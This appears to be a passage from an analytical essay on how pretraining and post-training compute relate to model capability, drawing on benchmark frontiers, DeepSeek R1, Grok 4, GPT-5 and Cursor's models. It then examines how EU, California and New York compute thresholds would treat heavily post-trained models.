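Small models can now score close to the maximum on MATH Level 5, which leaves larger models little room to do better. Larger models still have a clear lead on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. The estimates come from a formula that lets the effect of size change over time. At the latest date, the effect was stronger on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro, but it adds fewer points near the top of the scale. If size enters the formula as a natural logarithm, going from 13 to 70 billion parameters would raise the MATH boundary from 94 to about 98 and the MMLU-Pro boundary from 52 to about 70.

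The 13-billion-parameter boundary for MMLU-Pro more than tripled, while the compute boundary for the same test was stable. The parameter boundary covers a longer period and holds only model size fixed, so newer models could improve by training on more text, which adds compute. The compute boundary holds compute fixed. Hooker's examples and a stable compute boundary therefore conflict less than they seem to.

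The choice of tests matters too. Hooker used the leaderboard's first version, which had older tests. When Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to that version, they also found that on every test except MMLU, extra compute eventually brought little or no gain. They suspect the tests were too old or the questions had leaked. On the second version, compute still made a difference.

MATH Level 5 supports Hooker's argument more than the other tests do, because models trained with the same compute scored higher each year. At 10^24 FLOP the leaderboard models gave a boundary of 53.9 per cent. The estimate has since reached 94 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter model, which would use 10^24 FLOP if it were pretrained on almost 13 trillion tokens. A developer who planned a mathematics model from the older figure would have badly underestimated what that much compute could achieve.

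Better recipes did not improve every base equally, though. In the team's tests of newer models, the MATH boundary rose mainly at high compute and hardly changed at low compute. This fits Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, in which reinforcement learning improved models more when they had more pretraining.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post by tmychow, makes a separate argument for scale. It fits a trend to the eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Meta's training methods probably changed little in that time, so these models isolate the effect of extra pretraining better than models from different years can. The post finds that GPT-4.5, which it puts at ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scores on or above the trend. This result relies on outside estimates of OpenAI's compute. A commenter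 also points out that GPT-4.5 had two more years of post-training improvements than GPT-4, and that nobody can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training without the base models.

### Better mathematics or remembered questions?

The rise on MATH Level 5 could come partly from questions that leaked into training data, because the test is older than all of these models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many MATH problems when given only the beginning.

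Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks in a related test, AIME 2025, whose questions became public on 6 February 2025. Only models released after that date could have trained on them. The team predicted each model's AIME score from its MATH-500 score and checked whether the later models beat their predicted scores. They did, but the difference was small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.15, 90 models).

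The paper reasonably concludes that there is no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction* estimates the difference at 0.58 on the logit scale, enough to raise a predicted score from 50 to 64 per cent. Later models may also have had more training on competition problems, which would raise their AIME scores without any leak. And the check can't reveal leaked MATH questions, since every model in the comparison could have seen them. Memorisation may therefore explain some unknown part of the boundary's rise.

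### Stable scores on tests without written reasoning

Olmo 3 32B is a useful test of the boundaries because its pretraining took about 10^24 FLOP. In the Olmo team's own tests, the reasoning version scored 56.7 on GPQA and 93.8 on IFEval, well above the boundaries of 42.4 and 82.8. Even the instruct version exceeded both boundaries.

Post-training has improved since the leaderboard closed, which may explain some of this. But Zhang and colleagues included Olmo 3 in their later tests and still found that the old boundaries held on everything except MATH Level 5. For GPQA, the scoring method is a more likely explanation. The leaderboard's software scores GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR by checking which answer option the model gives the highest probability, so the model writes no reasoning, whereas on MATH and IFEval it writes out a response.

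The four tests with stable boundaries are therefore the four on which a model can't use a chain of thought. R1's 12-point lead over V3 on GPQA came from a test that allowed long reasoning, and most of that lead would probably not show up on a test that didn't. The stable boundaries are good evidence about what models know and can answer immediately, but they are little evidence about whether reasoning training has raised the scores models can reach on the same questions.

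The evidence from closed models is mixed. The team fitted a boundary to Epoch AI's scores for leading models with known or estimated compute. The boundary rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, but not visibly on MATH Level 5 or a mock AIME. This sample was far smaller than the leaderboard's, and the paper doesn't check whether its GPQA boundary stays stable over time.

Developers of closed models have also stopped increasing pretraining compute with every release. Transformer reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. One reason Transformer gives is that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. When a developer can choose between more pretraining and more post-training, a model with more pretraining compute need not be more capable.

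### What the boundary can't predict

The compute estimates are rough. The reanalysis covers only 3,663 of the leaderboard's 4,576 models, because the others lacked the token or parameter counts used in the rule. Errors in the remaining estimates have a limited effect because the curve uses the logarithm of compute. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves a model by only 0.3 on a scale where each whole step is a tenfold increase. But the rule counts only the base's pretraining, so a model with a long run of reinforcement learning gets the same estimate as a model on the same base with none.

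The boundary also depends on who submitted models, because it records what people achieved with the recipes they had. Zhang and colleagues accept that the real ceiling could be higher if the data include few models from a better recipe. Few of the people who adapted Llama 3 8B probably had anything like the compute that the Olmo team used for reinforcement learning, so "ceiling" overstates what the boundary shows.

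Even an accurate boundary doesn't predict how a given model will score. By design, about 98 per cent of models should fall below it, some of them far below. A developer with 10^24 FLOP can use the boundary to estimate what a very good open recipe would have scored on MMLU-Pro without written reasoning. But if we know only that a finished model used 10^24 FLOP, we can infer an approximate upper limit on its score, not how close it comes to that limit.

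The team handles new post-training recipes by continuing to check the line against new models. If a new kind of post-training raises the ceiling, too many new models will score above the old line, and it will need to be refitted. To reduce the testing needed, they worked out how to choose the most informative models, which gave nearly the same lines with about 20 per cent of the full testing budget, and with 5 per cent on GPQA and MuSR. The check can still detect a higher ceiling only after someone has released models that score above the line.

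## How much compute does post-training use?

Zhang and colleagues counted only pretraining when they estimated each model's compute. This leaves out very little for DeepSeek-R1, whose post-training used about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as training its base, and probably less than 1 per cent as many FLOP. Other developers have since used much more compute for post-training. In 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported that post-training one of its models took more compute than pretraining the base.

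### What R1 cost

DeepSeek published the GPU-hours for V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and for R1 in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It prices each hour on an H800, the Nvidia chip it used, at $2.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the base to long documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
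| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours and R1 on the same number for about 80 hours. Including the creation of fine-tuning data, this took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. That is 29 times the chip-hours used to post-train V3, but only 5.3 per cent of those spent on the base, so R1's total is about 5 per cent above V3's.

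A stricter count would leave out R1-Zero, because R1 wasn't trained from its weights, and would put R1's post-training at 1.7 per cent of the GPU-hours used to train the base model. But R1-Zero generated the first drafts of R1's cold-start examples, so DeepSeek could not have followed the same recipe without it.

### Why the FLOP share is smaller

Before DeepSeek published these hours, Epoch AI estimated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning from the details then available:

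8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The 8 FLOP cover generating each token and learning from it. Pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule, so R1-Zero's estimated training compute was about 20 per cent of that. Epoch AI took the numbers of questions and answers from an earlier DeepSeek model, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate.

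The guess was far too high. DeepSeek's revised paper reports 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. With the same average length of 4,000 tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the guess and about 0.2 per cent of pretraining. The published 101,000 H800 hours also rule out the guess, because they could yield at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP at Epoch AI's figure for the chip's top speed.

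Post-training's share of compute depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or FLOP, because reinforcement learning uses chips much less fully than pretraining does. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek's pretraining reached about 23 per cent of the chips' top speed. R1-Zero's training would have reached only about 1 per cent on the revised numbers, or 2 per cent if the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, which is low but plausible. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. They give lower figures for reinforcement learning because the chips spend much of the time generating answers. Their main text gives 5 to 20 per cent and their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent.

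The 5 per cent figure is therefore right for R1's cost, but the figure for FLOP is well below 1 per cent.

DeepSeek's total for V3 excludes earlier experiments, and its table for R1 omits the trials it ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older chips. Such work can cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies are 12 per cent for Z.ai and 23 per cent for MiniMax. The FLOP shares would differ from these spending shares, partly because experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs.

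### Other early reasoning models

Post-training was a small part of the total for other models of the time too. Making InstructGPT had taken OpenAI just under 2 per cent as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model that Nvidia built from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took 140,000 GPU-hours, or about 10^23 FLOP. That was less than 1 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the original model. Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is below 10^20 FLOP, or less than 0.01 per cent of pretraining compute.

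Neither model's training compute is a good guide to how much compute it took to invent reasoning training. Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on R1's answers, and Microsoft had used answers from o3-mini, so both models started with much of the skill that R1-Zero had to learn by trial and error. Epoch AI points out that a high score is little indication of how much reinforcement learning went into a model.

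In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. He said companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### From o1 to Grok 4

OpenAI said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI thinks this figure covers only reasoning training. OpenAI's chart of AIME scores against compute includes an early version of o1 that used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about a quarter of the problems. A model trained with that little compute in total, including pretraining, could hardly do that.

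OpenAI has not published the absolute amounts. Epoch AI guessed that o1 and probably o3 used less compute for reasoning training than the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It also estimated that if the tenfold increases continued every few months, reasoning training would take up a whole frontier compute budget within about a year and could then grow only as fast as that budget, roughly fourfold a year.

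Elon Musk's company xAI soon claimed to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Its *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much compute as before. A chart from the launch, which Ord reproduces, shows roughly equal amounts for the two stages. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said the company had used ten times more reinforcement learning compute than any rival model. Outsiders can't check this because rivals don't publish their totals.

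Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. If the chart is right and Grok 4's pretraining was no larger than Grok 3's, the second increase can't be in total compute, because adding an equal amount of reinforcement learning at most doubles the total. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3, which fits Musk's second figure.

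The chart may also show GPU time instead of FLOP. If both stages took the same number of GPU-hours, but reinforcement learning ran the chips at a quarter of the utilization, it would account for only 20 per cent of their combined FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million GPU-hours, about 84 times the total for R1 and its base, and cost $490 million. It warns that xAI's statements were often vague.

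### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A developer can also raise post-training's share of compute by pretraining less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which would make it the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor.

According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training's share of the total rises from 1 to 9 per cent, even though spending on it stays the same.

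This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives three reasons: large models are slower and more expensive to experiment on, good post-training data takes time to collect, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in programming. Lower running costs may have been another reason.

The argument relies on outside estimates and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than either model, because once post-training is a large share of training compute, tripling it nearly triples the total.

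SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all on GPT-4o's base, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of progress. The AI Futures Project's best guess, however, is that the released version of o3 was built on GPT-4.1.

### Shares reported in 2026

Composer 1.5, a programming model from Cursor, is the clearest case of post-training using more compute than pretraining. Cursor built it on the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold. The company reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

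Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. It says that 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 per cent is Moonshot's pretraining, Composer 2.5 took almost seven times as much compute as its base. Not all of the 85 per cent is post-training, because Cursor first pretrained Kimi further on a large collection of code, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

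These are a developer's own figures for models that specialise in one kind of work. A company that starts from someone else's base also has good reason to spend most of its budget on post-training. The figures show that post-training can account for most of the total compute, but not that it usually does. In Olmo 3 Think 32B, whose developers published every stage, reinforcement learning took only 8 per cent of the GPU-hours.

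### Ord on the price of further gains

Ord argues that reinforcement learning seemed to need little compute only because it started from almost nothing. He compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, which plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying run-time compute by 100 raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or about 16 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

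OpenAI's later chart, which covers o1 and o3, fits this. A 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent. In a separate comparison, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, so ten times the reinforcement learning had about the same effect as three times the run-time compute.

What a tenfold increase adds to the bill depends on where it starts. If reinforcement learning has used *r* times as much compute as pretraining, raising it tenfold multiplies the total by

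(1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*)

| Reinforcement learning before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Total compute rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3 and the third for the step beyond Grok 4. On his slope, both steps would add about the same number of points. In late 2025, he expected reinforcement learning to bring one or two more improvements that took little compute, and most gains after that to come from longer reasoning at run time.

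Ord's boldest claim is that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Earlier studies had found that 100 times more training compute was worth about 1,000 times more run-time compute, and he squares the 1,000 to convert it into reinforcement learning compute. An error in either conversion would change the answer enormously. Epoch AI also takes nearly the opposite view of the early reasoning models, that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, whereas by Ord's rule it would take 27 times as much reinforcement learning to match a tripling of pretraining.

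One reply to Ord is that training raises the best score a model can reach, however much run-time compute it uses. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 when both have very large run-time budgets, so developers can't simply replace training with longer answers. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning made long reasoning useful, but stresses that users pay for the extra tokens each time they use the model.

Another reply concerns Ord's explanation that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does. A constant disadvantage would shift the line on a logarithmic chart without flattening it. The line flattens if the disadvantage grows during training, which happens when answers get longer, as R1-Zero's did. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. Ord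 accepts that this may be part of the explanation. Developers might then reduce the effect by limiting answer length or using more varied training problems. One critic guesses that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, rather than a million times more.

The halved slope is the better-supported part of Ord's case. Several charts show it, but all are from OpenAI and most use the same mathematics test. The millionfold figure is too uncertain to plan around.

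### When pretraining stops dominating

Post-training that uses a tenth as many FLOP as pretraining makes total training compute 10 per cent higher than pretraining alone, which is about the difference between two similar pretraining runs. The total doubles if post-training uses as many FLOP as pretraining, which a developer can reach with a longer reinforcement learning run or a smaller base model.

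When post-training uses a lot of compute, two models built on the same base can differ substantially in total training compute. If Cursor used 20 times as much post-training compute for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, and Composer 1.5's post-training used at least as much compute as pretraining the base, then Composer 1.5 took at least 1.9 times as much compute in total. A metric based on total compute would reflect that update, but it barely changes from V3 to R1.

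But total training compute still wouldn't show how large the gain was. By Ord's slope, raising reinforcement learning compute from 1 to 100 per cent of pretraining compute would add about 30 points on AIME and double the total. Using the extra compute to double pretraining instead would probably improve the model less in mathematics and more in factual knowledge. As reinforcement learning becomes a standard part of training, two models with the same total may have quite different strengths, depending on how their developers divided compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

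A small amount of compute can also still make models built on the same base differ in capability. Fine-tuning on a small set of reasoning examples, as in s1, uses almost no compute compared with pretraining, and distillation will continue to need little compute for developers copying a stronger model. Larger amounts of reinforcement learning make total training compute more informative about developers that use it to discover new capabilities, but not about developers that train on the resulting models' outputs.

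## What does this mean for rules that rest on training compute?

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models need the closest oversight. All three jurisdictions count post-training as well as pretraining, so their totals would reflect the heavy post-training of Cursor's models but barely change from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, because R1's extra training added so few FLOP.

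### What European providers have to count

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU. It must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them.

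The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives the threshold as 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect that day, but according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) it mainly delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

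The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers in the original law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had not committed to an update.

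Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally include in the total all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

| Providers count | Providers can leave out |
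|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the weights | Testing, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Generating artificial training data that isn't public, including data they discard | Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier model whose weights they merged in or started from | Training the teacher model in distillation |
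| | Training reward models and other helper models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, it should count the compute for every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning, including those the model learns nothing from.

The exclusion for distillation matters most when comparing models built on the same base. A developer who trains a model on a stronger model's private answers counts the compute used to generate those answers, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. If the answers are public, the developer counts only the fine-tuning. For the 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the total would include almost none of the compute behind its 55-point lead on AIME.

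Providers can estimate FLOP from the model's size and the number of training tokens, or by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the average share of that speed they reached. Idle chips add nothing under either method, so R1's post-training would raise its legal total by less than 1 per cent. That total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

### One pretraining run, one model

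The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pretraining run, and it counts anything the same provider later develops from that run as the same model, whether before or after release. V3, R1 and their updates would therefore be one model under EU law, despite the 41-point gap on AIME.

If the base is above the threshold, this definition solves much of the problem, because the provider has systemic-risk duties for every version it makes, however little extra compute each one used.

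The definition is harder to apply near the threshold, because the guidelines don't explain how to treat separate branches. Suppose a provider pretrains a base with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes an instruct version and a reasoning version, each using a further 8 per cent of that compute. Each version has used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If both versions count as one model and their compute is combined, the total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it. Adding the branches together fits the Commission's definition, but counting them separately better describes the compute used to train each set of weights.

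The definition also affects when the rules apply. If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. The Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, so a version released in 2026 could also have until then if its developer post-trained it from an older base.

### Working through the numbers

The table applies the Commission's compute rules to five invented cases.

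| Who adds how much | Pretraining FLOP | Added FLOP | Total FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds 5% | 9 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^23 | 9.45 × 10^24 | No presumption of systemic risk |
| The developer adds 20% | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk |
| An outside firm adds 5% | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | The original developer keeps its duties and the firm takes on none |
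| An outside firm adds 40% | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 | The firm becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties |
| An outside firm adds 20% | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 | Neither has systemic-risk duties |

In the first two cases, the developer crosses the line once it adds more than about 11 per cent. It has to estimate its total before pretraining starts, and if it already plans to add 20 per cent, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Providers below the line have to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, so if the developer decides on the extra training later, it has two weeks from when it knows that the total will pass 10^25.

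This is less exact than it looks, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. A reported 9.45 × 10^24 could mean anything from 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, and the permitted error is several times larger than the 5 per cent the developer added. It also matters whether compute is counted in chip-hours or FLOP. If post-training took 20 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining but ran the chips at a quarter of the utilisation, it would add only 5 per cent in FLOP, and the developer would stay below the threshold.

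The three cases with an outside firm depend on the one-third rule. A firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the result only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original model took. For a base of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a firm adding 5 per cent is far below it. Cursor would probably be above the threshold with Composer 2.5, if Moonshot's pretraining accounts for only 15 per cent of that model's compute.

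The Commission set a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It says that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, and that the threshold is aimed mainly at the future. The evidence from pairs of models built on the same base suggests that many important modifications will never meet it. No threshold set at a plausible fraction of pretraining compute would catch a modification that used as little compute as the fine-tuning that produced s1.

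In the last row of the table, the finished model has used more than 10^25 FLOP, but nobody has systemic-risk duties for it. The original developer's model is below the threshold, and the outside firm added less than a third of the original compute. If the firm couldn't know or estimate the original compute, the same modification would create duties for it, because the Commission then replaces the one-third test with a fixed figure. For a base without systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10^23 FLOP, and the firm used many times that.

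The Commission's rule can accommodate these results, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change like the one from V3 to R1 could arguably qualify even at 5 per cent of the original training compute, but a firm couldn't be sure in advance.

### Other routes into and out of the EU category

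The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026. Annex XIII of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute used, benchmark results, the number of users, and whether the model handles images as well as text. The Commission could therefore designate a model like R1, but only after someone has noticed what it can do.

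A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models. It can support this with benchmark results or with forecasts based on how earlier models scaled. The provider has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards such as the filters on Claude Fable would not take a model out of the category. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify it again. A new version with much higher scores after more reinforcement learning would seem to be such a change.

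### California and New York

California's law SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The threshold is ten times Europe's, but the arithmetic is the same. If a base model was pretrained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, adding 5 per cent more compute would keep it below the threshold, while adding 20 per cent would put it above.

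The law is meant to prevent catastrophic risks, which include a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks and report critical safety incidents.

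California's SB 53 has no one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself uses or intends to use, so a firm that adds 5 per cent more compute to another company's model would most likely not qualify. The law also does not let an agency designate a model below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and R1's training used only about 3 per cent of that. The legislature anticipated the problem, and the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

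New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amended act uses California's definition of covered models. The original version applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million in compute.

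The original bill also had a clause for models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The clause would have addressed a weakness in both of the other laws, although many distilled models cost far less than that to train.

Under the final act, developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so some details of how developers must count could still change.

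### Is a rough filter good enough?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but should not by itself decide which safeguards a model needs. Compute suits that role because developers can estimate it before training and regulators can check it against the chips a company used.

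Gains from further training on the same base weaken this argument only a little above the threshold, since the filter has already selected the base and tests can then show how strong each version is. They weaken it more just below the threshold. If reasoning training is worth about ten times the pretraining compute, as Epoch AI estimated, a reasoning model on a base of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could match a plain model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on tests such as GPQA, but the filter would select only the plain model.

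R1 is an example of this failure. Its training compute was far below the EU threshold when it shared first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking. The ranking doesn't measure dangerous capability, but the EU category covers models that match the most advanced ones, and there is a good case that R1 was one of them.

The compute filter takes very little effort to apply, because developers already track their chip use and the Commission tolerates large errors in compute estimates. This is a strong reason to keep it. Capability gains between models built on the same base therefore weaken the case for making compute the only trigger for regulation, but the case for using it as one trigger still holds.

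Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) takes a harsher view, extending her doubts about scaling to regulation and arguing against fixed thresholds. Pairs of models built on the same base support her on one point, because total training compute can't rank V3 and R1 by capability. But they don't show that compute is uninformative, since the best scores on knowledge-heavy tests still rise with pretraining compute.

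Hooker suggests that if governments do use thresholds, they should adjust them as models change, for example by covering a fixed percentage of models with the most compute, and use them with other measures of risk. An adjustable threshold would stop the number of covered models growing every year. It would not help with R1, because raising the threshold would not capture models post-trained with little compute. The higher threshold that France and Germany wanted has the same drawback. To set a percentage, regulators would also need compute figures for every competing model, which takes more work than asking each developer whether it has passed a published number.

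### Leaving room for later improvements

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety margin. If cheap methods can improve a finished model, developers and regulators should act before its capabilities become dangerous, to allow for any gains from post-training.

Regulators could divide the compute threshold by the expected gain from post-training. If post-training is worth a factor of 10, a regulator who worries about plain models at 10^25 FLOP should set the threshold at 10^24. That would cover V3's base and, barely, Olmo 3 32B, the fully open model from a non-profit. If the factor is 100, the threshold falls to 10^23 FLOP. The Commission already uses 10^23 as an indicative sign that a model is general-purpose, so nearly every general-purpose model would count as a systemic risk.

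Same-base gains are the best argument for some margin, but they differ so much between tasks that the margin is hard to choose. A single factor would probably be too small for hacking and too large for tacit laboratory knowledge.

The margin makes more sense applied to test scores, which is closer to what Davidson and colleagues had in mind. A developer whose model tests somewhat below a dangerous level would treat it as having reached that level. This costs nothing extra for companies that already run the tests. The margin should be wider for open models, because a developer can't recall published weights when a new technique appears, whereas it can add safeguards to a model on its own service.

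### Triggers based on effective compute

AI companies tried to solve this problem in their safety policies by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to run new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI set the threshold at a twofold increase in its first Preparedness Framework, from the same year. Google DeepMind aimed in its 2024 framework to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

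R1 used almost the same raw compute as V3, so a trigger based on raw FLOP would not have required new tests. A trigger based on effective compute could have, depending on the benchmark. With the invented slope used earlier, R1's gain on AIME was equivalent to 32 times the compute, which would have triggered all three policies. Its gain on GPQA (2.9 times) would have triggered only OpenAI's, and its gain on SimpleQA (1.7 times) would have triggered none.

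Capability gains between models built on the same base therefore support the reason for using effective compute, but counting them gives up the main advantage of raw compute, which is that it is known before anyone tests the model. The effective compute added by post-training can only be worked out from the model's scores, so a developer has to test the model before it can tell whether the model should be tested.

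Later policies moved in that direction. Anthropic's October 2024 policy applied the fourfold increase to automated tests in risk-relevant areas, and called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. OpenAI's April 2025 policy covers new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards don't address.

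A company can apply rules like these at moderate cost, because it can run cheap automated tests on each version and save the expensive ones for large changes. A regulator would find them much harder to enforce, because it would need the company's scores, its estimate of how scores rise with compute, and a way to check both. Even specialists at Epoch AI could only put the gain between 1 and 100, and a legal threshold with that much uncertainty would lead to frequent disputes.

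### Counting the compute used to answer

R1's lead over V3 depends partly on its longer answers, which suggests adding run-time compute to the legal total.

R1 beat V3 on AIME even with equal token budgets, so run-time compute can't replace a measure of what training did to the weights. Run-time compute is also set separately for each use of a model, often by the customer.

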